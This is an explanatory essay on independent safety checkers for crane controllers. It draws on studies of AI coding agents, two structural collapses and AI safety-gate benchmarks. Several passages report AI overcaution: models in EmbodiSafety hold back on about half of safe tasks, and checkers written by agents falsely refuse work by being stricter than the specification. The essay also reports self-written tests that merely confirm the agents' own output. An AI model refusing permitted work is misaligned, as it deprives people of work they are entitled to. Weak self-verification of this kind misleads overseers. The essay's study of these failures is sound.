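Take 1,000 lifts by a crane. Every programmer gets 990 of them right. The other ten are fast turns with a heavy beam, and one programmer in ten forgets that the beam swings outward. The calculation for two programmers is then:

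- pfd of each program: 10/1,000 × 0.1 = 0.001
- chance that both fail: 10/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001
- pfd_A × pfd_B: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- covariance: 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099

The two programs fail together 100 times more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though nobody copied and the specification was clear. In the 1986 experiment, about 97% of the joint failures of an average pair were beyond what independence predicts.

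If both programmers work in the same way, they find the same inputs hard, and the covariance can never be negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller considered programmers who work in different ways. Suppose the second programmer simulates the whole movement and so never forgets the swing, but has a one-in-ten chance of mishandling ten other lifts, on sloping ground. No lift is hard for both, so the chance of a joint failure is zero, lower than if the programs failed independently.

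The benefit is much smaller when the hard lifts only partly differ. If five of the ten hard lifts are the same for both programmers, their programs fail together with probability 0.00005, which is half the earlier figure but still 50 times what it would be if they failed independently. The covariance is also hard to measure in practice. Knight and Leveson could measure it because they had 27 programs, but a crane maker usually has two. The argument about a "possibly perfect" checker avoids the problem, since no input is hard for a perfect checker.

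### The launch programs again, written by AI agents

In the 1986 experiment, 27 people wrote 27 versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write, run and repair code. The study combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples, and their programs were run on a 200-case acceptance test and a million inputs, as in 1986.

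Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Among the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs that passed never failed on the million inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if they failed independently. That is 3.7 times the expected number, against ten times in 1986, but one very bad program distorts the comparison. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so its failures would often coincide with others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, there were 419 shared failures, compared with 4.91 expected.

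Programs written in different languages or by different agents still had overlapping failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages whose failure patterns Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains them. The specification is clear, but the geometry is hard, and many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake can wrongly find that these points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

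In two other conditions, the specification did not make clear whether a program should measure an angle from the inside or the outside. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the rounded comparison the specification required, so programs from one model disagreed with the reference program on borderline cases. A clearer specification would have helped here, while for the circles a programmer would have needed to know more geometry.

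Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. A single program failed 387.44 times on average and a group 130.99 times, and 68% of the groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. I think the benefit is smaller than it looks, because the worst program accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not much more than the groups. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, probably because two of its programs made the same mistake about the circle.

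### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification may be unusual, so a broader study is useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and had groups of three or five of the remaining programs vote.

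A single program solved a problem completely with probability 0.88 on average. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues compared each gain with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The ratio was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, but only 0.27 and 0.24 when one model wrote all the programs. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the instructions made hardly any difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions.

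The best pair of models reached 0.97, while the stronger of the two reached 0.98 alone. A project that can choose one author may therefore do better with the best one than with a vote that includes weaker ones.

The failures overlapped more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for a checker, because a crane near its rated capacity is a boundary case. The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they checked the size of a grid instead of how its cells were connected.

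The twelve models were small or already ageing by July 2026, but stronger ones show a similar pattern. In November, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 programming requests. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed the same 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently, fewer than one such chain would be expected. Stronger models completed more requests, but mostly the same ones as the other models.

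### A veto differs from a vote

The programs in these experiments all solved the same problem, but a crane's checker has the easier task of checking a movement that the controller has already found. A veto also needs only one program to be right, while a vote needs a majority.

Giving each checker a veto increases false refusals. If two checkers each wrongly block 1% of safe lifts, and they block different ones, together they block 2%. A system that blocks a lift only when at least two of three checkers object would block hardly any safe lifts.

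The covariance still affects this arrangement. Popov and Strigini (2010) observe in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* that engineers argue about voting but rarely about checkers, although the same difficulties affect both, in a somewhat subtler form for checkers. One difficulty is testing. Suppose a checker misses ten of 1,000 invented unsafe proposals, a miss rate of 1%, and all ten are fast turns. If the controller's author also forgot the swing, nearly all the controller's unsafe proposals may be fast turns, and the checker may miss most of them. Engineers should therefore find out where the controller tends to go wrong and test the checker hardest there.

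Suppose a specification says "reach" without saying that it means the radius on the load chart. If both programmers measure from the tipping line instead, which is 4 metres closer to the load on the earlier hypothetical crane, both programs will treat a beam at 29 metres as if it were at 25. They will then allow 5.9 tonnes where the chart allows less than 5.3. A checker can avoid this shared error if its check doesn't depend on the misread term.

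A third program could check whether the outriggers on the side away from the load still press firmly on the ground. As a load pulls a crane over, the force on those outriggers falls towards zero. This program needs no load chart or definition of reach, so a misreading by either of the other programs' authors can't affect it. But it only works once the load is hanging, so the crane would have to raise the beam slightly and pause. It would also miss an overload that breaks the boom before the crane tips.

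Having the checker answer a different question removes only the misreadings specific to the controller's question. The two programs still have to agree on units and on which way is left, and they may share sensors. Engineers can list the facts that both programs need and have a person confirm each one on the real crane, for example by measuring the radius with a tape.

The evidence that different questions produce different failures is weaker than the evidence against independence. The experiments above varied the author, the language and the tools but kept the question the same. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) comes closest, but it varied the form of the answer. Models translated programming tasks into formal specifications, which are precise statements that a computer can reason about. When two translations were both wrong, they were wrong in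 exactly the same way in 25.23% of cases on one set of tasks and 10.07% on another. When the two used different formal languages, the figures fell to 21.88% and 5.72%, so writing the same idea in another notation helps a little. It is reasonable to expect that asking a simpler question would help a lot, but that still needs its own experiment.

### One AI model as the author of both programs

A small company could now have a single AI model write the controller, the checker and the tests in one afternoon. Because the same model wrote both, the controller and the checker would probably have trouble with the same inputs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a second agent from the same model family, reading code without a specification, can only compare the code with itself, and that two such agents together miss almost as much as one.

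Agents already write checkers for their own work without being told to. In *BrickWright*, Pun, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra for 512 toy-brick models with no colliding or floating parts. The agent wrote and ran programs to test 424 of its designs. Only 69% of the 512 models were valid, which leaves about 157 faulty ones. Even if all 88 models without a self-written test were faulty, at least 69 of the tested models were faulty too.

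This does not prove that the tests shared the designs' mistakes, because a test may have covered only floating parts, or the agent may have stopped before fixing what it found. When the researchers supplied a building toolkit with its own validator, all 512 models were valid. The same validator did the grading, so this mainly shows that agents can satisfy a good checker when they have one. The validator did not check whether the models would stand up.

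*AuXSpec* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a shared mistake. Each of its problems comes with a formal statement of what a correct answer must satisfy and a small program that tests answers against it. A mathematical proof can confirm that the two agree. In one set of problems, human review and proofs revealed 14 wrong statements. Nine had already passed the proof of agreement because the program contained the same error. A person found those errors by comparing each statement with the original description of its problem.

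Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared ways of separating the author from the checker. One model wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, along with its own tests. They then ran each set of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults and counted how many it caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program, in the same conversation | 85.1% |
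| The same model, in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
| Another company's model, in a fresh conversation | 85.1% |

The fresh conversation helped because the one that wrote the original program had implemented some subtle rules correctly but had not tested them. The other company's model did no better, but the study compared only one pair of models, and that model may have been weaker. Sion and April also hoped to study shared misreadings, but found none because the model's original programs were all correct. Their result therefore concerns forgotten tests, and is not evidence that the same model can safely write both programs for a crane.

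The fresh model was also good at spotting unclear requirements. From the specification alone, before it saw any code, it raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. The first author's own tests never revealed the ambiguities that the researchers had planted in one of the services. On a crane project, a question such as "measured from where?" would have exposed the misreading of "reach" before anyone wrote any code.

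Asking a second model to read the finished code works much less well. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, written for the same request. The models judged individual programs correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while others rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. Using another company's model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. A bare failure message from an outside test was more useful, and led agents to repair about a third to a half of their mistakes in one round.

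Whether the second author can read the specification also matters. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), AI testers with the written specification caught 90% of the bugs in one set of real library code, while testers without it caught 40%. On two other sets, testers without the specification guessed at the unstated rules and rejected correct code 68% and 100% of the time, while testers with it never rejected correct code.

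False refusals are a common fault of checkers that AI agents write. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of four agents wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of 291 tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that such checkers accepted valid answers less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. The programs that agents wrote to test their own checkers often confirmed only the answers those checkers already allowed. A crane's checker might wrongly refuse every beam over 12 metres because its author assumed a limit that nobody had set.

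If the project uses one model to write both the controller and the checker, the engineers can give it the specification in a fresh conversation, without the controller's code, and have it list what is unclear before it writes the checker. A person should answer those questions and work out the correct results for the hard lifts by hand, such as a 5.4-tonne beam turning at 2.2 turns a minute. If the model also works out those results, it can leave the load's swing out of the controller, the checker and the test, and no disagreement between them would reveal the mistake.

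## What do structural collapses show about independent checks?

Structural engineers were checking each other's designs long before robots had safety checkers, so their profession has a longer record of checks that went wrong. Two collapses are especially well documented. In 1991 the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform sank in a fjord, and in 2018 a footbridge in Miami fell onto a busy road. These cases can show how checks fail but not how often, because errors caught in review don't lead to public inquiries.

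### Who may check a design

In Britain, how independent a check needs to be depends on how unusual the design is. *The management of temporary works in the construction industry* (2010), from the workplace safety regulator HSE, sets out four categories for temporary works (the props, scaffolds, crane bases and other structures that make building work possible).

| Category | Kind of design | Who may check it |
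|---|---|---|
| 0 | A standard arrangement that needs no new calculation | Another member of the site or design team |
| 1 | A simple design, such as props for an opening in a single-storey brick wall | Another member of the design team |
| 2 | A more complex design, such as an excavation or a foundation | Someone who took no part in the design and whom the designer did not consult |
| 3 | A complex or innovative design | Another organisation |

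HSE took the categories from the 2008 edition of a British Standard. The current edition is BSI's *Temporary works. Management procedures for the control of temporary works* (2024). In categories 2 and 3, the checking engineer must also produce separate calculations, according to the *Temporary works design and checks certificate*, a form from the construction industry's training board, CITB.

HSE also describes two permits that come closer to a check before a machine acts. Where necessary, a contractor issues a "permit to load" before a temporary structure takes any weight, and a "permit to dismantle" once the permanent structure is strong enough to stand without it. The temporary works coordinator should have the authority to stop the job.

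Road bridges have similar categories. Under the February 2025 version of National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), since replaced, a separate organisation checks the most complex structures, and the approving authority must agree that the organisation has the right experience. The authority does not review the calculations itself, so the checking team may be the last people to examine them. The designers and the checking team are not allowed to exchange calculations, but they may compare results as they go and use the same method of analysis. Separately written programs often share mistakes, and two engineering teams using the same method could too.

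### The wall that sank Sleipner A

Sleipner A was designed to stand on the North Sea bed, supported by a concrete base 110 metres high. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upward as shafts to support the deck. Where the cells met, there were small triangular gaps called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with seawater as the base was lowered, so their walls had to hold back the water.

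On 23 August 1991 engineers were lowering the base of the Sleipner platform in a fjord near Stavanger to test it before fitting the deck. Fitting the deck would put the base about 20 metres deeper than it would ever sit in use. A tricell wall broke about 5 metres short of the planned depth (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000, *Failure of an Offshore Platform*). Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, and the base sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The total loss was about $700 million.

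The designers had calculated the forces with a finite element program, which divides a structure into small blocks and works out the forces in each. They used 23,000 blocks for the whole base. Shear is the force that makes one slice of a material slide past the next. The operator, Statoil, found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of their correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). The Norwegian research institute SINTEF gives the same 47% shortfall, while *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, puts it at about 45%.

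The shear in such a wall grows from zero in the middle to a maximum at the ends. The program calculated an average for each block, which hides the peak if the blocks are large. They were large because the available computers could not handle smaller ones across the whole base. Some were also skewed, which made even the average wrong. NAFEMS rebuilt the wall in a simplified model with similarly skewed blocks. The shear was off by 48% at the point where the program calculated it, and by 62% if an engineer used that value for the end of the wall.

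The wall should have been able to withstand 1.5 times the pressure it would meet. That safety factor covers underestimating the force by up to a third, so the 47% underestimate exceeded the margin.

### What a hand calculation gives

Take a horizontal strip of the wall, 1 metre high and 5 metres long, with water pressing evenly along it. The two ends are alike, so each carries half the load:

shear at each end = pressure × length ÷ 2

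Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 65 tonnes per square metre. The strip carries 65 × 5 = 325 tonnes, or about 163 tonnes at each end. An analysis that found only 53% of the correct shear would have given about 86 tonnes. NAFEMS does the same calculation for a pressure of 1 newton per square metre and gets 2.5 newtons at each end.

The sum ignores nearly everything in the computer model, including the thickness of the wall and the stiffness of the corners. It is still exact for the shear, because the two ends must together support the load however stiff they are. It does not use blocks, so it cannot repeat the program's mistake. A second finite element analysis with the same blocks would probably have confirmed the wrong answer. A crane's checker could use a similar sum before the crane releases a beam. If the support forces in the controller's structural model do not add up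 to the beam's weight, the model has an error.

The designers also overestimated the wall's strength, which the hand calculation does not give. They used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that overstated how much lengthwise compression strengthened the wall. Collins and colleagues compare the water depth at which the wall should have failed with the depth at which it did.

| Depth of water above the wall | Metres |
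|---|---|
| Depth the wall had to resist safely | 70 |
| Depth at which it should fail, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 |
| Failure according to the code's formula | 120 |
| Failure according to the later analysis in Toronto | 62 |
| Estimated depth at the actual failure | 65 |

Sources differ slightly on the actual depth, and some put it at 67 metres. The Toronto team's figure of 62 metres is close either way, but the team already knew that the wall had failed, and the firm that designed the platform had hired them. The figure did come from their first run, before any adjustment, which supports their method. Like the designers' analysis, theirs was a finite element calculation, but their program had a better account of how reinforced concrete cracks, so the collapse is not evidence against computer models in general.

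NAFEMS concludes that a hand calculation would have been sufficient, which is right for the force but probably too strong for the design as a whole. If the formula's 120 metres assumes the correct shear, as it seems to, an engineer with the right force and the official formula would still have approved the wall, because 120 is more than 105. Statoil also found that correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed a separate analysis that nobody had done. Ivar (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, counts two errors, the inaccurate analysis and poorly arranged steel, while Statoil counted three.

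An official formula is part of the specification, so if it is wrong, a designer and a reviewer who both follow it will make the same mistake. A crane's controller and checker have the same problem if they use the same load chart. Only a test on a real crane, or a calculation from the crane's weights and dimensions, could show that the chart is wrong.

The stirrups, bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below the place where the wall broke. The Toronto team calculated that extending them higher would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water, for a total of about 82 metres. That would have been enough to survive the test, but well short of the required 105 metres.

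### Software that chose what to check

The design software checked several thousand places on the platform's base under several hundred combinations of loads and identified the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. It did not list the ends of the tricell walls because it calculated too low a force on them and too high a strength. The engineers therefore focused on the places the program had already identified.

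Statoil found few independent evaluations of the main analysis and said that the internal controls of the builder and a subcontractor should have revealed the errors. Collins and colleagues note that expensive and very formal quality assurance did not detect them either. A crane project would repeat the mistake if the checker calculated clearances only for obstacles that the controller had marked as close. In certified control, the controller submits evidence with each proposal, and the checker avoids this mistake by testing whether the evidence covers the whole lane.

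On the day of the sinking, Norwegian Contractors, which built the bases, told Shell that the base of the Draugen platform contained the same error. Shell stopped work on the base and ordered new analyses from its own staff and from outside. After about three months, these agreed with the builder's full-scale tests on sections of wall, and work resumed. Shell's manager for the base said that from then on all the important conclusions had to go to independent experts. The problem would be larger with software, because a flaw in one crane's checker is present in every crane that runs the same version.

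For the replacement base, the engineers went back to the hand methods used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. They had designed the whole base and built most of it before the new computer results were ready. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* reports that they also used much more reinforcing steel. The base was successfully joined to its deck in April 1993, but because of the extra steel, this does not prove the hand calculations were accurate.

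### The Miami footbridge

The footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) had a concrete deck and canopy, joined by a single row of concrete struts along the middle. On 15 March 2018 its 53-metre main span, still under construction, fell onto the road below. One worker and five people in vehicles died.

According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the collapse began at the joint where the last two struts met the north end of the deck. One strut sloped at about 32 degrees and pushed outward along the deck. Steel bars and friction had to keep it from sliding off the end.

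The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the sliding force on the joint. FIGG had run four computer models. One gave a force of about 900 tonnes, but FIGG designed the joint with results from two others, which gave less than 450. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG used the lower results. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the span with different software and got between 819 and 837 tonnes. FIGG's figure was too low by about 385 tonnes, or 46%.

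FIGG had also overestimated the joint's resistance by about 20%. Designers normally multiply a structure's weight by 1.25 to be cautious. But at this joint, the weight pressed the surfaces together and increased the friction, so multiplying it by 1.25 overstated the joint's grip. The Federal Highway Administration recommends multiplying by 0.9 in such a case, although the design code did not explicitly require this. A crane's checker could make the same mistake by rounding every weight up, which is cautious for the load but overstates how well the counterweight keeps the crane from tipping.

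The two errors together made the joint look about 2.2 times as safe as it was (1.2 ÷ 0.54). The NTSB roughly estimated that the joint had little more than a quarter of the steel it needed.

FIGG's own models gave results that differed by a factor of two, yet no one was required to stop and explain the difference. A second calculation is of little use if the designer can choose between the answers. The Swedish railway signals mentioned earlier, by contrast, turned red when their two programs disagreed.

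### A review that left out the joints

Florida required an independent review for a bridge this unusual. Its rules were stricter than the British ones on one point, because the reviewer had to use different programs and processes from the designer's. FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but the state insisted on a separate firm.

Louis Berger, an engineering firm, first offered to do the review for $110,000, while two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do it for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten. The written scope of the work did not change.

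The reviewer did use a different program to analyse the finished bridge as a single structure. He calculated the forces in the struts, but not in the joints or at each stage of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for this had not been agreed. The firm still signed letters certifying that the plans met state and federal requirements.

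The Miami reviewer met the demand for a different program but still missed the error, because the reviewer used it to analyze the wrong parts of the bridge. At Sleipner, even a rough calculation would have found the wrong force, because someone would have had to apply it to the right wall. The Miami review also left out the state in which the bridge fell, with the main span standing alone on its two supports. A crane's checker that tests only the finished frame would likewise leave out the stages of construction, so each building step needs its own calculation.

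Louis Berger also lacked the state's qualification for complex concrete bridges. The state had turned down its application in 2013, but a technical error put the firm on the state's online list of qualified firms. FIGG relied on a printout of that list instead of asking for the official letter, and the state did not compare the firm's certificates with its own records.

The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the state's manual had required a qualified reviewer to verify the forces in every joint. The manual only implied this, with general words such as "comprehensive" and "thorough". A reviewer short of time can interpret such words narrowly, whereas a list of the joints makes an omission visible. A checker's specification should likewise name each limit and each stage of the work that the program must test.

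### A repair that nobody reviewed

The joint cracked on 24 February, when workers removed the supports under the span and the span first carried its own weight. On 10 March a crew moved the span into place over the road and then released the tension in two steel rods inside the sloping strut, as planned. The cracks grew sharply and became more than 40 times as wide as engineers often accept in reinforced concrete, but FIGG's engineer repeatedly told the other firms that the cracks were not a safety concern.

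FIGG's remedy was to tighten the rods again. This had some logic, since the damage had grown straight after their release. But a rod at 32 degrees pulls mostly sideways. For every 100 tonnes of tension,

- pressure holding the joint together = 100 × sin 32° ≈ 53 tonnes
- push towards the end of the deck = 100 × cos 32° ≈ 85 tonnes

FIGG's design assumed that each tonne of pressure added a tonne of friction. Even on that generous assumption, tightening the rods added 32 tonnes more push than resistance. This figure leaves out resistance from the steel bars, but they were already failing. The crew had just finished tightening the rods when the span fell.

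A change to the design would have needed an independent review. FIGG did not consider the work a change because it would return the span to an earlier condition. The NTSB disagreed. The span now rested on different supports, the cracks had grown, and part of the joint had already slid. Reversing an action does not restore the earlier state if the structure has since changed. A crane's checker should therefore treat "undo the last step" as a new proposal and test it against measurements of the structure's current condition. A checker that relied on the drawings would have assumed an undamaged joint and might have allowed the work. National Highways' rules address part of the problem by requiring the approving authority to accept structural changes made during construction.

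Bolton, Perez, the firm inspecting the work for the university, later said that someone at a meeting that morning had asked for a review before the work went ahead. The specialist inspector for the rods learned of the job only that day and was not on site. The state, the university, the contractor, the inspecting firm and FIGG knew about the cracks, but none closed the road, although several had the power to close it or ask for its closure. Five eastbound lanes and one westbound lane stayed open under the span.

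Both the review and the repair had a procedure for checking, but neither check could stop the work. The price had limited the review before it began, and the repair crew went ahead despite the request for a second review. A crane's checker has the authority these people lacked only if the hoist cannot move without its approval. If a site manager can switch the checker off to keep to a schedule, it lacks that authority too.

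### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Structures often show warning signs before they fail. The Miami joint had visible cracks for 19 days. For the last five, the span stood over the road, which someone could have closed. A faulty line of code in a checker gives no visible sign, and the crane works normally until the one lift that depends on that line.

The effect of an error in a structural calculation also tends to grow with the size of the error. Underestimating a force by 20% uses up part of a safety factor of 1.5 and may never do any harm. In a program, one wrong character can turn every refusal into permission, and a larger margin in the formula doesn't help if the program never applies the formula.

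An engineer reviews a design once, over several weeks, while an automated checker examines each command as it comes. This is an advantage because a jack that needed the checker's permission for every pull could not have started without it. Nobody can negotiate a smaller check for a lower fee on a busy day, either. However, the checker's coverage depends on the money spent writing it, and any check the budget left out will be missing on every later job.

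A person can notice a problem outside the assigned task, but a program cannot notice that it lacks a rule. The Miami reviewer knew that the joints needed analysis, but the bridge still collapsed because he had no way to refuse approval on the grounds that he had not examined them. Programmers can give an automated checker a way to refuse by listing the kinds of lift it covers and having it reject all others.

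The strongest lesson from Sleipner is that a rough calculation can expose a mistake in a complex one. This works because the forces on a structure at rest must balance, so an engineer can check any model's answer against a fact that does not come from the model. The same approach works for a crane's loads, reach and clearances, but not for recognising a worker in a camera image.

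## Can a learned model be the checker?

A learned model can do part of the checker's work, and some rules require one, but the models tried so far make too many mistakes to be the final check. Comparing a load with a rated capacity takes only arithmetic, but enforcing "Do not lift over people" requires telling a person from a stack of pallets in a camera image, and nobody has a formula for that.

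### Finding a person under the load

Singh and Seif (2026), at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, built a test for one danger, a worker under a hanging load, and described it in *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection*. Real site footage contained too few examples, so they generated 55 short video clips. In 27 of them, a worker stays under the load for at least a second.

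Their system uses a learned detector to find the workers and the loads, and ordinary geometry for the rest. It treats a load as hanging if the load's lower edge is far enough above the feet of a nearby worker, draws a zone beneath the load that widens towards the ground, and tests whether anyone's feet are inside. It scored 0.757 on F2, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. A program that called every clip dangerous would have found all the dangers and been right 49% of the time, which gives

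F2 = (5 × 0.49 × 1) / (4 × 0.49 + 1) ≈ 0.83

So the system did worse than an alarm that is always on. Singh and Seif built it mainly to study how far software can disguise workers' appearance without hiding the danger, and they say it is not ready for use on sites.

People also found the clips hard to judge. Two annotators judged each one, and their agreement was 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each of them called about half the clips dangerous, they gave the same answer on roughly 65%. A checker's specification therefore has to define the forbidden zone in metres, and the site needs sensors that can measure it. A single camera may not be enough, because the load can block its view of the ground during lowering. *Crane Lowering Guidance Using a Attachable Camera Module for Driver Vision Support* (2026) describes a camera attached to the side of the hanging load.

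### Ordinary instructions in ordinary places

Other dangers arise only from the combination of a harmless instruction and a harmless scene. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a living room where lighting a scented candle is safe on the coffee table but may start a fire on the windowsill next to the curtains. On a building site, "put the pallet down by the gate" is a reasonable request unless the gate is an emergency exit, and the lift would pass every test of load, reach and clearance in either case.

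Lu and colleagues made 1,512 pairs of this kind, each with a safe and a dangerous instruction for the same picture. A model had to approve the safe one and reject the dangerous one, so approving everything scored zero. On average, the 13 models tested got both answers right in 24.1% of the pairs. They approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but rejected only 30.1% of the dangerous ones. Most of these models date from 2025.

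Newer models make the opposite mistake. In November, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 robot tasks, each with one picture or a sequence of pictures. A model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question or add a safety condition, and in the sequences it could also correct a failure or call a person. The table shows how often three recent models went ahead when they should have refused, asked, added a condition or called someone, and how often they held back when going ahead was safe.

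| Model | Went ahead wrongly, one picture | Held back wrongly, one picture | Went ahead wrongly, sequence | Held back wrongly, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 47.0% | 10.2% | 31.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave a false pass in about one of every 22 dangerous cases and a false refusal in about half of the safe ones. Its decisions were fully correct, including the reason and the next action, on 56.1% of the single pictures and 61.5% of the sequences, the best results of any model that Cui and colleagues had not trained themselves.

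Training changed the kind of error the models made. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, after which neither went ahead wrongly on any sequence, but both held back on 71.9% of the safe ones. The pictures came from a video generator and the test deliberately includes awkward scenes, so error rates on routine lifts could be lower. Even so, the measured rates are far from what machine-safety standards demand. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced another set of physical safety tests, says AI systems would have to close such gaps before they could meet ISO 13849-1, the standard used to grade crane controls.

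### Turning hazards into a contract

One way to use an unreliable model is to let it look for hazards and leave the decision to ordinary code. In April, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, described SafeGate, which does this for robots that take spoken or written commands such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". It has six stages:

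1. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, the robot's abilities and whatever the system knows about the person. It looks for four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), first in the task alone, then in this place, then for this person. It also lists important facts that are missing, such as the daughter's age.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote. A template states, in formal terms, the conditions that prevent the hazard. If no template fits, the system marks the hazard as unmatched.
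3. Ordinary code applies fixed rules in order. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers to a person if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing, or if the model was unsure about a critical hazard or whether a severe one could be prevented. Otherwise it authorises the command.
4. The system combines the templates into a contract, which lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that stop the robot.
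5. A planner writes a list of actions. A verifier steps through the list without moving the robot and tests the contract at every step. If repeated repairs fail, it rejects the command.
6. While the robot works, a monitor tests the contract before and after each action and halts the robot at the first violation.

A contract for the crane's beam might require that nobody is within 3 metres of the load, that each connection has at least two tight bolts before the hook opens, and that work stops if the wind passes 10 metres per second. SafeGate's last stage would need changing, because its halt is final and rejects every later action, so a crane that halted while holding a beam would not be allowed to put it down.

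Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 invented tasks. They compared SafeGate with two language models working alone and with two systems that check plans against written rules, SELP and RoboGuard. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o, a model well behind those of late 2026.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands authorised (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
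| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most informative because both systems used the same model. Splitting the job into small questions and having fixed rules make the final decision nearly doubled the number of safe commands that passed the check, and no unsafe commands passed.

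By the formula for failure-free trials, no false passes in 100 attempts shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%, and only for commands like those in the test. The remaining tasks were ambiguous, and the right response was to ask a person. SafeGate asked on 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o alone asked on 91.3%. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that this needs work. In a simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but the test included no safe tasks, so it doesn't show how often SafeGate would block one needlessly. Obi and colleagues also ran the later stages on a real robot but reported no counts.

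SafeGate's weak point is its last rule, which authorises any command the earlier rules have not stopped. If the language model lists no hazards and no missing facts, the fixed rules have nothing to act on and the command passes. The rules are predictable, but they cannot catch a hazard the model failed to list. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) cites evidence that when a model reasons step by step about an image, its confidence can reflect how well the answer fits its own reasoning instead of what the image shows.

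### A model that inspects the plan

A learned model can also give the verdict itself. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a robot arm working at a table. A small model picks the rules that seem to apply from a list of safety rules in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 uses them, with the task and a photograph, to write a plan. Another model, the Safety Inspector, then receives the task, photograph, rules and plan, and answers pass or fail.

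When a plan fails, the Inspector sends a corrected list of rules back to the planner, which tries again. After three failed attempts, the robot calls for human help. The limit matters because each retry gives an unsafe plan another chance to pass. With the independent 5% error rate used earlier, the Inspector would pass at least one of three unsafe plans 14% of the time.

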